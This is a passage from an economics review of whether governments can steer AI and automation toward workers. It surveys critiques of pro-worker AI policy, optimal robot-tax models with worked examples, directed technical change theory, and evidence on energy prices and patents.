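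His most damaging point is that the book has no example of a government or union pushing an inventor toward a different technology for the workers' benefit. The unions that Acemoglu and Johnson praise won training for machines that were already coming. The 2026 essay doesn't provide an example either, since its best case, electronic health records, is about adopting a technology rather than inventing one. Governments have tried to influence invention in other cases, as when the United States halted research on labor-saving farm machines in 1979, but stopping one kind of research is easier than starting another.

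### Nobody can know

*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) makes the stronger claim that a technology's effect on jobs cannot be known when the choice has to be made. People expected cash machines to eliminate bank tellers, but the machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and gave tellers other work. Spreadsheets led to careers in financial analysis, and satellite navigation led to delivery apps. The institute gives no figures for these cases and chose them because they turned out well. Still, they show that the jobs a tool creates may appear only after it has spread, and in another industry.

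Inventors are no better at predicting how a technology will be used. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), another think tank, notes in *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* that the inventor of the laser was still looking for uses for it in 1964. To identify a so-so technology, officials would have to know whether it replaces labor, how much it raises productivity, and what later inventions will build on it. Automatic telephone switches looked like a pure loss for the women who had worked as operators, many of whom ended up out of work or in worse-paid jobs. But later groups of young women found other work without a large fall in pay, and the switches led to today's digital networks.

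In a later Noahpinion post, *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, Smith is blunter and calls steering "basically impossible". The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted the end of human radiologists, but demand for them boomed. Smith adds that employment rates are about where they were before ChatGPT, so the AI we already have may be good for workers and interference could make things worse. But this evidence is about tools already in use, and workers can keep their jobs and still lose pay.

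Acemoglu and Johnson explain the radiologists by saying that a full diagnosis takes situational and social intelligence that the machines lacked, but this explains the outcome after the fact rather than predicting it. They concede in *Power and Progress* that automation taxes are "currently not practical" because automation is hard to tell from other uses of digital technology. They suggest subsidizing technologies that raise the labor share, but officials can measure that effect only once a technology is in use. Even then, the effect on workers can be unclear. The US patent office began adding AI search tools in 2021, and by June 2024 nearly 80% of its examiners had used one. In the 2026 essay, Acemoglu and his co-authors still give only a "tentative" yes to whether this is pro-worker, because it depends on whether examiners use the time they save to make deeper comparisons or simply work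 faster. If they can't confidently classify a tool after years of use, officials have little hope of classifying one that doesn't exist yet.

They avoid the problem by not judging individual products. They admit that targeting is difficult "in the abstract" and propose setting goals in health care and education, where government already pays much of the bill and the work is hard to automate. Some of their proposals need no forecast. Officials could tax hiring and software equally without knowing what the software does to jobs. The knowledge objection is therefore a strong argument against a list of approved tools but a weak one against removing an existing bias. AEI's warning that policy could lock in today's ideas about work also applies to some policies more than others. A ban on telephone switches might have delayed later networks, but a modest prize for tools that help nurses would leave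 everyone else free to try something different. Leaving the market alone can also lock in a direction, because of path dependence.

### Government would choose badly

Even a government that knew which tools to support might not support them. EIG worries about regulatory capture, in which companies end up shaping the rules that govern them. Only a few firms can afford to train the most advanced models, they know far more about them than officials do, and a goal like "complement workers" is so vague that a company could claim almost any product meets it. The largest firms could help write rules that keep smaller rivals out. Acemoglu and his co-authors would respond with stricter antitrust enforcement and a team of AI experts inside government. These are the right remedies, but they need the competence and independence that EIG doubts governments have, and the three economists themselves say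 that steering requires "state capacity that we currently lack".

Smith worries that if a panel of experts had to approve new technologies, American companies would wait while their Chinese rivals went ahead. That would be a serious drawback, but Acemoglu and his co-authors do not propose such a panel. The concern applies less strongly to the limits they suggest on untested AI at work. EIG does not object to public research money, which it says differs from steering because grant reviewers do not ask about the demand for labor. The proposal is for reviewers to start asking, which would give applicants a reason to describe whatever they were building as good for workers.

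Licensed professions, like AI companies, have positions to protect. The American Medical Association has for decades resisted letting nurse practitioners do more of what doctors do. Acemoglu and his co-authors want to loosen such restrictions, and Gans observes that doctors would hardly call that pro-worker. Under the essay's definition the doctors would have a case, because a tool that lets nurses diagnose makes a doctor's expertise less scarce. An agency told to favor tools that raise the value of expertise would hear that argument from every licensed profession, and the definition would give it no clear grounds to reject it.

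## The case for sharing the income instead, and when steering is second best

A government can tax and spend even if it can't tell good tools from bad ones. Many economists would let firms build and buy whatever makes the economy most productive, and then use taxes and benefits to help the people who lose out. They see steering as second best, a policy to fall back on when sharing the income is too difficult or wasteful.

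Actual proposals combine steering with sharing the income. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies into "brakes", which buy time by limiting automation; "steers", which influence the choices of employers and workers; "buffers", which strengthen the safety net; and "shifts", which rethink matters such as the length of the working week and who shares in the wealth from AI. Its "steers" include policies that don't affect which technologies people invent, so the term is broader than "steering" is here. Economic theory offers the most guidance on how to divide the job between steers and buffers, which depends largely on how much it costs to transfer a dollar from one person to another.

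### Enlarge the pie, then divide it

Suppose a new technology raises the income of machine owners by $30 and lowers the income of workers by $20. If the government takes $25 from the owners and gives it to the workers, both groups are $5 better off. If it blocks the technology, the $10 net gain is lost. A similar transfer can make both groups better off with any technology that raises total income, so a government that can move money freely should let output be as large as possible. Economists call this goal production efficiency.

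*Steering Technological Progress*, by Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Joseph Stiglitz of Columbia University, starts from this case. Firms in competitive markets choose the technology that yields the most output. The government would choose the same technology, so it has no reason to interfere.

Diamond and Mirrlees (1971) showed that production efficiency can remain the right goal even when taxes discourage people from working. Under their theorem, a government should not tax goods that firms use in production, such as robots. But the theorem requires a government that can set a different tax rate for every good and every kind of labor. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017) point out in *Should Robots be Taxed?* that an income tax can't do this, because two people who earn the same amount pay the same tax even if robots threaten one of them and help the other.

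### What changes when sharing is costly

Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that a country could sustain very large transfers politically if many people could no longer earn a living. They also think that jobs give people identity and meaning as well as income. Their 2020 draft therefore goes to the opposite extreme and assumes that the government can't move money between people at all. It can influence incomes only through technology. Firms would develop a technology until one more step added nothing to output. The government would prefer to stop where

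Σᵢ θᵢ × u′(cᵢ) × F_lA × lᵢ = 0

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | How far firms take the technology, for example how much they automate |
| F_lA | How much one more step of A changes the pay for a unit of labor (or of capital) |
| lᵢ | How much labor (or capital) person i supplies |
| cᵢ | What person i consumes |
| u′(cᵢ) | Marginal utility, the good that one more dollar does person i, which is smaller for richer people |
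| θᵢ | The weight the government puts on person i's welfare |
| Σᵢ | Add up over everybody |

F_lA × lᵢ is the change in one person's income. The rest of the expression weights that change by how much the person needs the money and how much the government cares. The government stops when the weighted gains no longer exceed the weighted losses. To make firms stop at the same point, it charges them a tax on each step of

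τ = −F_lA × Cov(u′(cᵢ), lᵢ)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high for the same people. For labor, it is positive if the people who most need money get most of their income from work. A technology that lowers their pay has a negative F_lA, so the minus sign makes the result a tax, while a technology that raises their pay receives a subsidy. With more than one input, the government multiplies the terms for each input and adds the results.

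Suppose an economy has one worker, who supplies a unit of labor, and one owner, who supplies a unit of capital. A dollar does the worker three times as much good as the owner, so on a scale with an average of 1 their marginal utilities are 1.5 and 0.5. One more step of automation costs the worker 10 cents and brings the owner 30 cents. Firms would take the step, because total income rises by 20 cents. The government is indifferent, because 10 cents × 1.5 equals 30 cents × 0.5. The covariance is 0.25 for labor and −0.25 for capital, so the tax is 0.10 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.25, or 10 cents per person. The total for both people is 20 cents, which equals the firms' gain.

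In the 2025 version, the government can transfer money, but some of it is wasted, and the waste grows with the size of the transfers. The government should then steer as long as the output it gives up is smaller than the waste it avoids. If transfers waste nothing, the best policy is again to maximize output.

### Better machines may raise wages more than better workers do

The formula implies subsidies for technologies that raise workers' pay, which are not always the ones that make workers more productive. Most economists think capital and labor are gross complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. Korinek and Stiglitz show that in this case a government that wants higher wages should favor capital-augmenting progress, which makes machines more productive, over what economists call labor-augmenting progress, which makes workers more productive.

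Suppose the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines is 0.5 and output is 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners 40. If machines become 10% more productive, output rises to 103.8 and wages to 64.6, while owners' income falls to 39.2. If workers become 10% more productive instead, output rises to 105.8 but wages only to 61.0. More productive workers make labor more plentiful relative to machines, which limits the rise in wages, so most of the gain goes to owners.

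This is in tension with the draft's summary, which gives intelligent assistants as an example of a technology that is good for workers. Later in the draft, Korinek and Stiglitz class such assistants as labor-augmenting and add that ride-sharing, another technology of this type, seems to have lowered drivers' returns. The summaries of the 2025 and 2026 versions omit the example of intelligent assistants.

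The result also depends on a fixed supply of machines. If investors keep adding machines until the rate of return is back where it started, as the task model assumes, the ranking reverses: wages in the example end up at 66 after the improvement in workers and at about 64 after the improvement in machines. Capital-augmenting progress is therefore better for workers only while machines are scarce.

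### A robot tax in numbers

Korinek and Stiglitz apply their theory to robots that do exactly the same work as people. Let output be the square root of K × (L + R), with 100 units of other capital (K), 25 workers (L) and as many robots (R) as firms choose to buy at 0.8 each. Because robots and workers are interchangeable, firms buy robots until the wage falls to the price of a robot plus any tax. The tax revenue goes to the workers.

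| Tax per robot | Robots | Wages | Workers' income with tax revenue | Capital income | Output after paying for robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 31.3 | 51.3 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 22.5 | 23.1 | 27.8 | 50.9 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

The first 0.1 of robot tax gives workers 3.1 and loses about 0.4 of output, or roughly 13 cents for each dollar they gain. The next 0.1 gives them another 1.9 and loses 0.9, or 45 cents for each dollar. A small tax loses little output because the last few robots firms buy are worth barely more than they cost. If getting a dollar to workers through ordinary taxes and benefits wastes 20 cents, the best robot tax is about 0.07, and benefits should provide the rest of the support. If benefits wasted nothing, the best robot tax would be zero. A government that cared only about workers and had no other way to help them would set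 the tax at 0.2, which would keep robots out altogether.

### When labor loses its value

The 2025 version adds that as technology makes labor less valuable, steering becomes more useful up to a point and then less useful.

As workers get poorer, the value of steering can rise at first and then fall. Poorer workers need larger transfers, and larger transfers waste more, so raising pay directly becomes more valuable. But steering works by changing what labor earns, and when labor earns almost nothing, even a large percentage change is a small amount of money. Suppose steering can raise pay by 10%. If workers earn $100 and each extra dollar of pay saves 10 cents of waste on transfers, steering is worth $1. If they earn $50 and each extra dollar saves 30 cents, it is worth $1.50. If they earn $10 and each extra dollar saves 40 cents, it is worth only 40 cents.

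Suppose the price of a robot in the example falls from 0.8 to 0.1, which takes the economy past the threshold. Without a tax, total wages are 2.5 and capital income is 250. A tax of 12.5%, the same rate as the 0.1 tax in the table's second row, raises wages only to 2.8 but brings in revenue of 24.4. Workers gain a lot, but nearly all of the gain is tax revenue that the government pays out to them. The robot tax is now mainly a way of sharing income, and the government might as well ask whether a different tax would do that better.

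In the 2026 version, optimal policy shifts toward redistribution beyond the threshold, and the remaining steering aims more at people's well-being than at their productivity at work. For example, it could make work more satisfying or lower the price of things that poorer people buy. Korinek and Stiglitz derive the threshold only in theory, and a later section discusses whether AI is near it.

### How large should a robot tax be?

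Most researchers who study robot taxes assume that governments already have an income tax and ask what a robot tax could add. Guerreiro and colleagues divide workers into routine ones, whom robots can replace, and non-routine ones, whom robots help. In their model, the government wants to support routine workers but sees only incomes, so non-routine workers can qualify for the support by working less.

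Suppose a machine operator earns $15 an hour and an engineer $50. The operator makes $30,000 in 2,000 hours, and the engineer can make the same in 600 and enjoy the free time. If a robot tax raises the operator's wage to $16 and lowers the engineer's to $48, the operator makes $32,000, and the engineer needs about 667 hours to match it. The engineer then has less to gain from passing as a routine worker, so the government can be more generous to actual routine workers.

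With a model fitted to American data, Guerreiro and colleagues find an optimal robot tax of 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and zero after that. Older routine workers can no longer change occupation, so helping them doesn't distort their choices. Young people still can, and generous support for routine work would discourage them from learning something else. The government must therefore promise to end the tax and keep that promise, even though in every later decade it would gain by taxing robots again to help the routine workers of the time. Bill Gates had proposed a robot tax for another reason, to replace the taxes that displaced workers no longer pay. In this model there is no overall loss to replace, because automation raises total tax revenue.

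In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning make few assumptions about how production works and derive the optimal tax on robots from estimates of how much robots have changed wages at different points in the income distribution. The tax is between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, as Dizikes reported in *Should we tax robots?* (2022). Werning thinks that supporters of a steep tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". The estimates draw partly on Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of robots in the United States, whose findings on employment other researchers dispute. A smaller effect on wages would presumably imply a smaller tax.

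Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2023) also finds that a government should interfere with robot adoption, but that taxing robots differently from other equipment adds close to zero extra gain. Most of the benefit comes from adjusting the income tax.

These economists disagree about how a robot tax should change over time. Thuemmel would subsidize robots while they are expensive and tax them once they get cheap. Costinot and Werning find that the optimal tax may fall as automation spreads, because each additional robot then matters less for inequality. But none of them finds a case for a large tax, mainly because the income tax already does much of the redistribution. This weakens the case for making steering the main policy.

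The results don't transfer directly to AI, which can take over the work of well-paid professionals. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) models this case and finds that a tax on AI becomes optimal once people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones. These studies also leave out one purpose of steering, which is to change what gets invented. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, robots get cheaper at the same pace regardless of the tax, so the tax changes only how many of them firms buy. If a tax also led inventors to work on something else, the best rate could be higher.

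### Which taxes could pay for it

Sharing the income requires something to tax, and governments now rely heavily on taxing labor. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) calculate that a labor tax can raise at most 46% of output when the labor share is 60%, 18% when it is 20%, and under 5% when it is 5%. These figures use an illustrative value of 0.5 for how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls.

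They would turn to taxes on consumption. A constant tax on spending falls on existing wealth as well as on wages, because owners pay it when they spend. It does not penalize saving, since spending next year is taxed at the same rate as spending today. Replacing all American taxes would require a rate of about 37.5%. They acknowledge that evasion and administrative costs limit how high the rate can go. If it reaches that limit, they would add a tax on capital income, even though this discourages investment.

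Korinek and Lockwood apply the principle of production efficiency to AI. Under this principle, a family should pay tax on an AI tutor, as it would on other purchases, but a bakery should not pay tax on the AI that keeps its accounts, because the tax would push it toward a more expensive way of making bread. For the same reason, they would mostly avoid taxes on robots and computing hardware until autonomous AI systems absorb a large share of the economy's resources for purposes other than human consumption. They list steering among the measures for the period before that, while labor still matters.

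*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) makes a weaker case for the consumption tax. In its analysis, the tax lowers inequality in the long run, but by less than a policy aimed at the scarce input (computing hardware and robots). The tax also reduces what people can buy with a basic income.

A tax on pure profit is another way to raise money without discouraging automation. A firm that keeps 80 cents of every dollar of profit does best with the same number of machines as a firm that keeps the whole dollar. Actual corporate taxes can affect that choice through their rules on deductions. Leaving automation unchanged is an advantage to someone who wants to maximize output, but a drawback to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, because the firms in their model already automate too much.

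Their objection applies to the idea of growing first and sharing later. Production efficiency means getting the most out of people and machines, and leaving firms alone achieves it only if prices reflect true costs. When firms automate to avoid paying workers more than they could earn elsewhere, or lay people off without counting the sales their rivals lose, the economy may produce less than it could. A government would then want to correct those decisions even if it could share income without any loss.

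### Redistributing without touching the technology

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, design taxes that don't steer the technology. Unlike most models of automation, theirs includes the people who build the AI. Engineers and researchers gain most, because AI companies compete with other employers for them. Workers whom AI can replace, such as customer service staff, lose, because their wage can't exceed the price of the AI that does the same job. Pay for a third group, which includes nurses and managers, rises in line with the economy.

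Jackson and Kanik consider taxing engineers and paying the replaceable workers, at a tax rate that depends on the policy's goal. The figures below use their formulas and assume that the two groups are the same size, that each group earns 50 when firms start to use AI, and that only engineers can build AI. Productivity is measured relative to that starting point.

| Productivity of AI | Pay of replaceable workers | Pay of engineers | Tax on engineers that restores the others' old pay | Tax on engineers that equalizes pay |
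|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 35 | 71 | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 25% | 38% |
| 16 | 12.5 | 200 | 19% | 47% |

The first tax rises and then falls. The replaceable workers can never lose more than the 50 they started with, while the engineers' pay keeps growing, so a smaller share of it eventually covers their loss. The second tax keeps rising because the gap between the groups keeps growing. Ensuring that nobody is worse off therefore takes a much lower tax than ensuring equal shares.

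Retraining does not narrow the wage gap in this model, because the ratio of the two wages depends only on AI's productivity and on how companies build it. Training more engineers would let more people earn the higher wage, but it would also make AI cheaper and lower the wages of the workers it can replace.

A monopoly on AI leaves less total income to share, because the monopolist keeps its price high, which slows adoption. The government can tax the monopolist's profits, but early on this can't cover displaced workers' losses, because profits are tiny while AI is only slightly cheaper than people. In one simulation, profits are large enough only once AI is about six times as productive as when firms began to use it. Until then, the government must tax engineers too. Capping the price of AI at the competitive level works better, since it restores the lost output.

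All of this depends on Jackson and Kanik's assumption that people work the same hours whatever their tax rate. Taxing an engineer then doesn't reduce output, and under that condition Korinek and Stiglitz would not steer either. The assumption is harder to accept at 47% than at 19%, since some engineers could work less or move to a country with lower taxes. If they did, every transfer would reduce output, and it would again make sense to do part of the redistribution by steering technology.

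## Does invention follow prices? The theory

Steering can replace some redistribution only if inventors respond when a policy changes what is profitable. The robot-tax models leave out this response, but the theory of directed technical change includes it. In this theory, inventors choose which inputs to try to save or make more productive based on profit, so a tax, a subsidy or a change in the workforce can alter what they invent.

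### Early versions

The British economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that a change in the relative prices of inputs "is itself a spur to invention", aimed at saving whichever input has become more expensive. In 1962 the historian H. J. Habakkuk used similar reasoning to explain why nineteenth-century American manufacturers mechanized faster than British ones. Workers were scarcer and more expensive in the United States, so a machine that replaced them saved more money. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu 2010) collects other examples. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that the spinning jenny spread quickly in Britain but slowly in France and India because wages there were too low for the machine to save much money. Mark Elvin, a historian of China, suggests that low wages also led the Chinese to abandon a sophisticated wheel for spinning hemp that was first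 used in the fourteenth century.

The economist W. E. G. Salter pointed out a gap in this reasoning in 1960. A firm wants to cut its total costs, and a dollar saved on materials is worth as much as a dollar saved on wages, so high wages alone don't make labor-saving inventions more attractive than others.

Charles Kennedy offered a way around this in 1964. He assumed that inventors face a trade-off between making workers more productive and making machines more productive, and that the gain from each depends on how much firms spend on workers and on machines. If wages are 60% of costs and machines are the other 40%, making workers 1% more productive cuts costs by 0.6%, while making machines 1% more productive cuts them by 0.4%. Inventors therefore lean toward making workers more productive. But Kennedy didn't explain who pays for the research or how they earn the money back.

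### What an inventor earns

Acemoglu supplied that explanation in a series of models that began in 1998. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, sets out the general version. Take an economy with skilled and unskilled workers. Each group makes its own kind of good, with machines designed for that group. An inventor who patents a new machine sells copies to every firm that employs the right workers. The profit from inventing for skilled workers, relative to the profit from inventing for unskilled ones, is

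profit_H / profit_L = (p_H / p_L)^(1/β) × (H / L)

H and L are the numbers of skilled and unskilled workers, p_H and p_L are the prices of the goods they make, and β is the share of each good's revenue that goes to workers.

The first term is the price effect. When a good sells for more, firms buy more machines to make it, so inventors earn more from machines that make expensive goods. These are usually goods made by scarce workers. The second term is the market-size effect. A machine costs the same to design whether a thousand workers use it or a million, so inventors prefer to design for large groups of workers.

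These effects pull in opposite directions when one group grows. If more people get a college education, the goods they make become cheaper, but inventors have more users to sell to. The outcome depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers. Replacing the prices with the quantities that determine them gives

profit_H / profit_L ∝ (N_H / N_L)^(−1/σ) × (H / L)^((σ−1)/σ)

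where N_H and N_L are the numbers of machine designs for each group and ∝ means "is proportional to". If σ is above 1, the exponent on H/L is positive, so the market-size effect wins and inventors turn toward the group that has grown. If σ is below 1, the price effect wins and they turn toward the group that has become relatively scarce.

The relative wage depends on the same quantities:

w_H / w_L ∝ (N_H / N_L)^((σ−1)/σ) × (H / L)^(−1/σ)

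Suppose a new design costs the same to develop for either group. Inventors then shift their effort until both kinds of design are equally profitable, which happens when N_H/N_L is proportional to (H/L)^(σ−1). Putting this into the wage formula leaves

w_H / w_L ∝ (H / L)^(σ−2)

Now double the number of skilled workers relative to unskilled ones, and set all the ratios to 1 beforehand.

| Elasticity (σ) | Relative wage of skilled workers at first | Relative profit from inventing for them | Relative number of designs after invention adjusts | Relative wage after invention adjusts |
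|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 2.5 | 0.76 | 1.52 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

In the middle row, the number of skilled workers doubles, so their relative wage falls to 0.63. The price effect alone would cut the relative profit from inventing for them to 0.63 as well, but with twice as many workers to invent for, that profit rises to 1.26. Inventors respond by inventing more for skilled workers, and their relative wage recovers to 0.71.

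In every row, invention shifts the relative wage back toward the group that grew. Acemoglu calls this weak bias, and in 2007 he showed that it holds for a much broader class of technologies than these machines. It holds even in the top row, where inventors turn away from skilled workers and toward unskilled ones. The new machines help unskilled workers make more goods, and because customers want the two kinds of goods together, skilled work becomes more valuable.

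Strong bias means the response is large enough to outweigh the original fall in pay, so an increase in a group's size raises its relative pay. In this model it requires an elasticity above 2, as in the bottom row. It also requires that the people who choose the technology are not the ones who hire the workers. If each firm developed its own technology and nobody else could benefit from it, a larger group would always earn less.

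Acemoglu used the theory to explain why the pay premium of American college graduates fell in the 1970s, when their numbers grew quickly, and then rose steeply in the 1980s. The bottom row shows the same pattern, but a well-known estimate by the economists Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy puts the actual elasticity at about 1.4. The 2002 model can produce strong bias at an elasticity below 2 if each invention for a group makes the next one for that group easier. So the theory is consistent with the rise in the premium but doesn't establish its cause.

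Because of the market-size effect, a government that wants tools for electricians or nurses can encourage their development indirectly by training more of these workers. Developers then have more customers, and the government doesn't need to judge any particular tool. But unless the bias is strong, the electricians who were already working still end up earning less relative to everyone else.

### When expensive labor encourages invention

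Weak bias is a problem for policies that try to steer invention by making labor expensive. If employers hire fewer people, invention shifts toward technology that lowers the value of an additional worker.

High wages can encourage or discourage invention. They increase the savings from a machine that replaces people, but they also leave fewer people to use new tools and reduce the profits of the firms that would buy them. Acemoglu (2010) shows that the result depends on how better technology changes the marginal product of labor, the extra output from one more worker. Scarce labor encourages invention when better technology lowers that marginal product and discourages invention when better technology raises it.

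Habakkuk's account therefore needs technology of the first kind, which lowers the marginal product of labor and is uncommon in economic theory. In the Cobb-Douglas function, the most common formula for an economy's output, the elasticity is exactly 1 and better technology always raises labor's marginal product. Technology that multiplies each worker's output can lower labor's marginal product, but in an economy with only workers and machines, this happens only if the elasticity between them is less than capital's share of income. If workers earn 60% of income, the elasticity must be below 0.4. In the earlier example, where the elasticity was 0.5, making workers more productive still raised wages slightly, from 60 to 61.

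Machines that take over tasks from people fit much more naturally. In one version of that model, where output also depends on a third input such as land, improving these machines always lowers the marginal product of labor, so expensive labor always encourages the invention of more machines.

The same paper gives a numerical example of a minimum wage in such an economy. Scaled up so that 1,000 people have jobs at first, the example starts with a wage of 4 and technology at 0.75, on a scale where 1 would leave no work for people. The government then sets a minimum wage of 5. If technology stayed the same, employment would fall to about 716. But the higher wage makes it worth inventing more automation, so technology moves to 0.80 and employment falls to 512. Total wages fall from 4,000 to 2,560. Output can still rise, because a company that sells technology keeps only part of the technology's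 value and so would invent too little without the minimum wage.

This result assumes that firms compete for workers and pay the going wage. Where workers bargain for part of any gain, a wage floor can have the opposite effect. Suppose a warehouse has to pay $15 an hour to someone whose work is worth $14, and a tool would raise that value to $18. Without the floor, the worker might earn $12 and would ask for a share of the extra $4. With the floor, the wage stays at $15, so the firm keeps the whole gain and has more reason to buy the tool. Some economists think high minimum wages in continental Europe encouraged firms to adopt technologies that helped unskilled workers, partly for this reason.

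Prices can also redirect invention where steering it would not raise output. Acemoglu compares an economy in which technology suppliers have market power, or firms learn from one another, with one in which each firm pays the full cost of its own technology and gets the full benefit. In the second economy, firms already choose the technology that gives the most output. They will choose a different one if wages change, but a small push toward it beforehand would not have raised output. Steering there could be worthwhile only for its effect on who gets the income.

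### Automation and new tasks compete for researchers

The models so far mostly treat technology as helping one group or another. In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) apply the same logic to the choice between automating tasks and creating new ones. Researchers work on whichever is more profitable. As in the task model, automation is profitable if the machine is cheaper than the person. A new task, typically a more complex version of an old one, is profitable if a person can do it better than a machine does the old one.

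The profits from each kind of invention change as automation advances. Automation raises productivity more than wages, so people become cheaper relative to what they produce. Suppose a task costs $30 when a person does it and $24 when a machine does, so automating it saves $6. If automation elsewhere lowers the cost of using a person to $26, automating this task saves only $2, while any new task that needs people becomes about 13% cheaper. Some researchers therefore switch from automating tasks to creating new ones. Under the right conditions, both kinds of invention continue and the labor share stays constant in the long run.

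This is the theory's own most important argument against steering, because it means too much automation would partly correct itself. The correction can fail in several ways.

The simplest is that machines become too cheap. If a machine did the task above for $10 instead of $24, the fall in labor costs would reduce the saving only from $20 to $16, so researchers would have much less reason to switch. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, the economy eventually automates every task.

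The correction may also be only partial. If a burst of automation is temporary, the labor share recovers. But if AI makes automation permanently easier to invent than new tasks, researchers settle on a mix of inventions that leaves people with fewer of the tasks and a lower labor share. In their summary for a general audience, Acemoglu and Restrepo write that new tasks need not arrive as fast as automation does, and that there is "no guarantee" that the correcting force is strong enough.

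Finally, the stable balance the market returns to may contain too much automation. Researchers respond to the wages firms pay, and if those wages include rents, the profit from automation exceeds what the economy gains from it.

When Acemoglu and Restrepo include workers with different levels of skill in their model, a burst of new tasks increases inequality during the transition, because more skilled workers are better at new tasks. A burst of automation also increases inequality.

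### Why an early lead can last

When automation gets ahead of the creation of new tasks, creating new tasks becomes more profitable, and vice versa. In other markets, a technology that gets ahead becomes more profitable to develop further, so its lead grows. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) sets out the standard model of this, in which researchers choose whether to improve "clean" or "dirty" machines, such as those that run on renewable energy or fossil fuels.

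Each improvement builds on the best existing machine of the same kind. A researcher who makes a machine 5% better gains more if the machine is already good, and if the two kinds are close substitutes, customers flock to the better one, which enlarges its market. Left alone, researchers keep improving dirty machines because dirty machines had a head start. This is path dependence. If both kinds are equally easy to improve, the relative profit from clean research is approximately

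profit_clean / profit_dirty ≈ (1 + q) × (A_c / A_d)^((1−α)(ε−1))

Suppose the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty inputs is 3, machines make up one-third of production costs, and dirty machines are twice as good as clean ones. Clean research is then only 40% as profitable as dirty research, and a subsidy for clean research has to raise its profit by about 150% before anyone will do it.

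Once researchers switch, clean machines start to catch up and the required subsidy shrinks. When clean machines are 80% as good as dirty ones, a subsidy of about 35% is enough. When they are equally good, the government can end the subsidy and researchers will continue because clean research is now more profitable, so a temporary subsidy can have a permanent effect.

A temporary subsidy may have to last decades, and delay makes it longer and more expensive. If research improves whichever kind of machine it works on by 2% a year, closing the gap in this example takes about 35 years. If the government waits ten years before starting, dirty machines will by then be 2.4 times as good as clean ones, closing the gap will take another 45 years, and the subsidy will have to start at about 230%.

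All of this depends on the clean and dirty inputs being close substitutes. With α at one-third, the elasticity of substitution has to be at least 1.5. If it is between 1 and 1.5, clean machines can still overtake dirty ones, but the growth they bring also raises demand for the dirty input, so pollution keeps growing unless the government intervenes permanently. If it is below 1, the economy needs both inputs, and avoiding disaster requires stopping growth.

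Acemoglu and colleagues find that the best climate policy uses a carbon tax to reduce today's pollution and a research subsidy to redirect invention. A carbon tax alone could do both, but it would have to be so high that it would damage current production unnecessarily. By analogy, a tax on automation high enough to redirect research would also stop firms from using worthwhile automation, so research funding should do much of the redirecting.

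In a two-country version of the model, where a richer North invents and a poorer South imitates, Acemoglu and colleagues also find that regulation in the North alone may be enough if the inputs are close substitutes. The analogy with AI is weaker here, because China develops its own AI and would not have to copy American tools.

Research is only one source of lock-in. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) contrasts this model with an older literature in which infrastructure, regulation, skills and past investments keep an energy system in place. A firm that has reorganized its offices around automated customer service has similar sunk costs. So a subsidy that ended as soon as the research became profitable could end too early.

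The two models have opposite implications for temporary steering. If automation and new tasks behave like clean and dirty energy, a government can steer researchers toward new tasks for some years, and they will continue after it stops. If the 2018 race model applies instead, the effect wears off, because an abundance of new tasks raises demand for labor and therefore wages, which draws researchers back to automation. A supporter of steering can't rely on path dependence to make a subsidy last and also accept the race model's self-correcting force, at least for the same technologies at the same time. Acemoglu gives path dependence more weight in his essays on AI, but nobody has measured which force is stronger for AI.

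### What a case for steering AI needs

The theory makes steering possible under particular conditions:

1. Inventors have to respond to profit strongly enough, and soon enough, for a realistic tax or subsidy to change what they build. The models assume this, and only evidence can settle how large the response is.
2. Profit has to be a poor guide, because of rents, lost sales or research whose benefits go to others. Otherwise the case rests on steering being a cheaper way to help workers than transfers are, as Korinek and Stiglitz argue.
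3. The policy has to change the profit from one kind of invention relative to another. A subsidy for all AI research would raise the return on automation as well as on new tasks. The government must either tell the two apart or use a policy that doesn't depend on sorting them, such as lower taxes on hiring.
4. The favored technology has to raise the demand for labor. Making workers more productive doesn't always do that.
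5. For a temporary policy to last, a lead in one kind of research has to make more research of that kind profitable. If it doesn't, the government has to keep paying for as long as it wants the effect.
6. Machines can't be so cheap that automating a task pays whatever happens to wages. Past that point, more new tasks would only give researchers more to automate.

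## Evidence from energy: fuel prices, carbon markets and clean technology

Energy offers the longest record of whether inventors respond to changes in prices and policies. Fuel prices have risen and fallen sharply since the early 1970s, governments have taxed fuel and capped emissions, and patent offices have kept detailed records of inventions throughout. Economists usually count patents by application date because those counts closely follow research spending. However, the counts give trivial and important patents the same weight and miss inventions that firms keep secret, so they are a better guide to the direction of research than to its value.

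### Fuel prices and patents

American inventors applied for 10 solar energy patents in 1972, just before the first oil crisis, then 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975 (Popp 2003, *Lessons From Patents*). *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp 2002) tested whether other energy technologies followed the same pattern, using American patents from 1970 to 1994. It measured each technology's share of all domestic applications, so that a change in patent law would not look like a response to fuel prices. It also accounted for how useful existing knowledge was, judged by how often later patents cited earlier ones.

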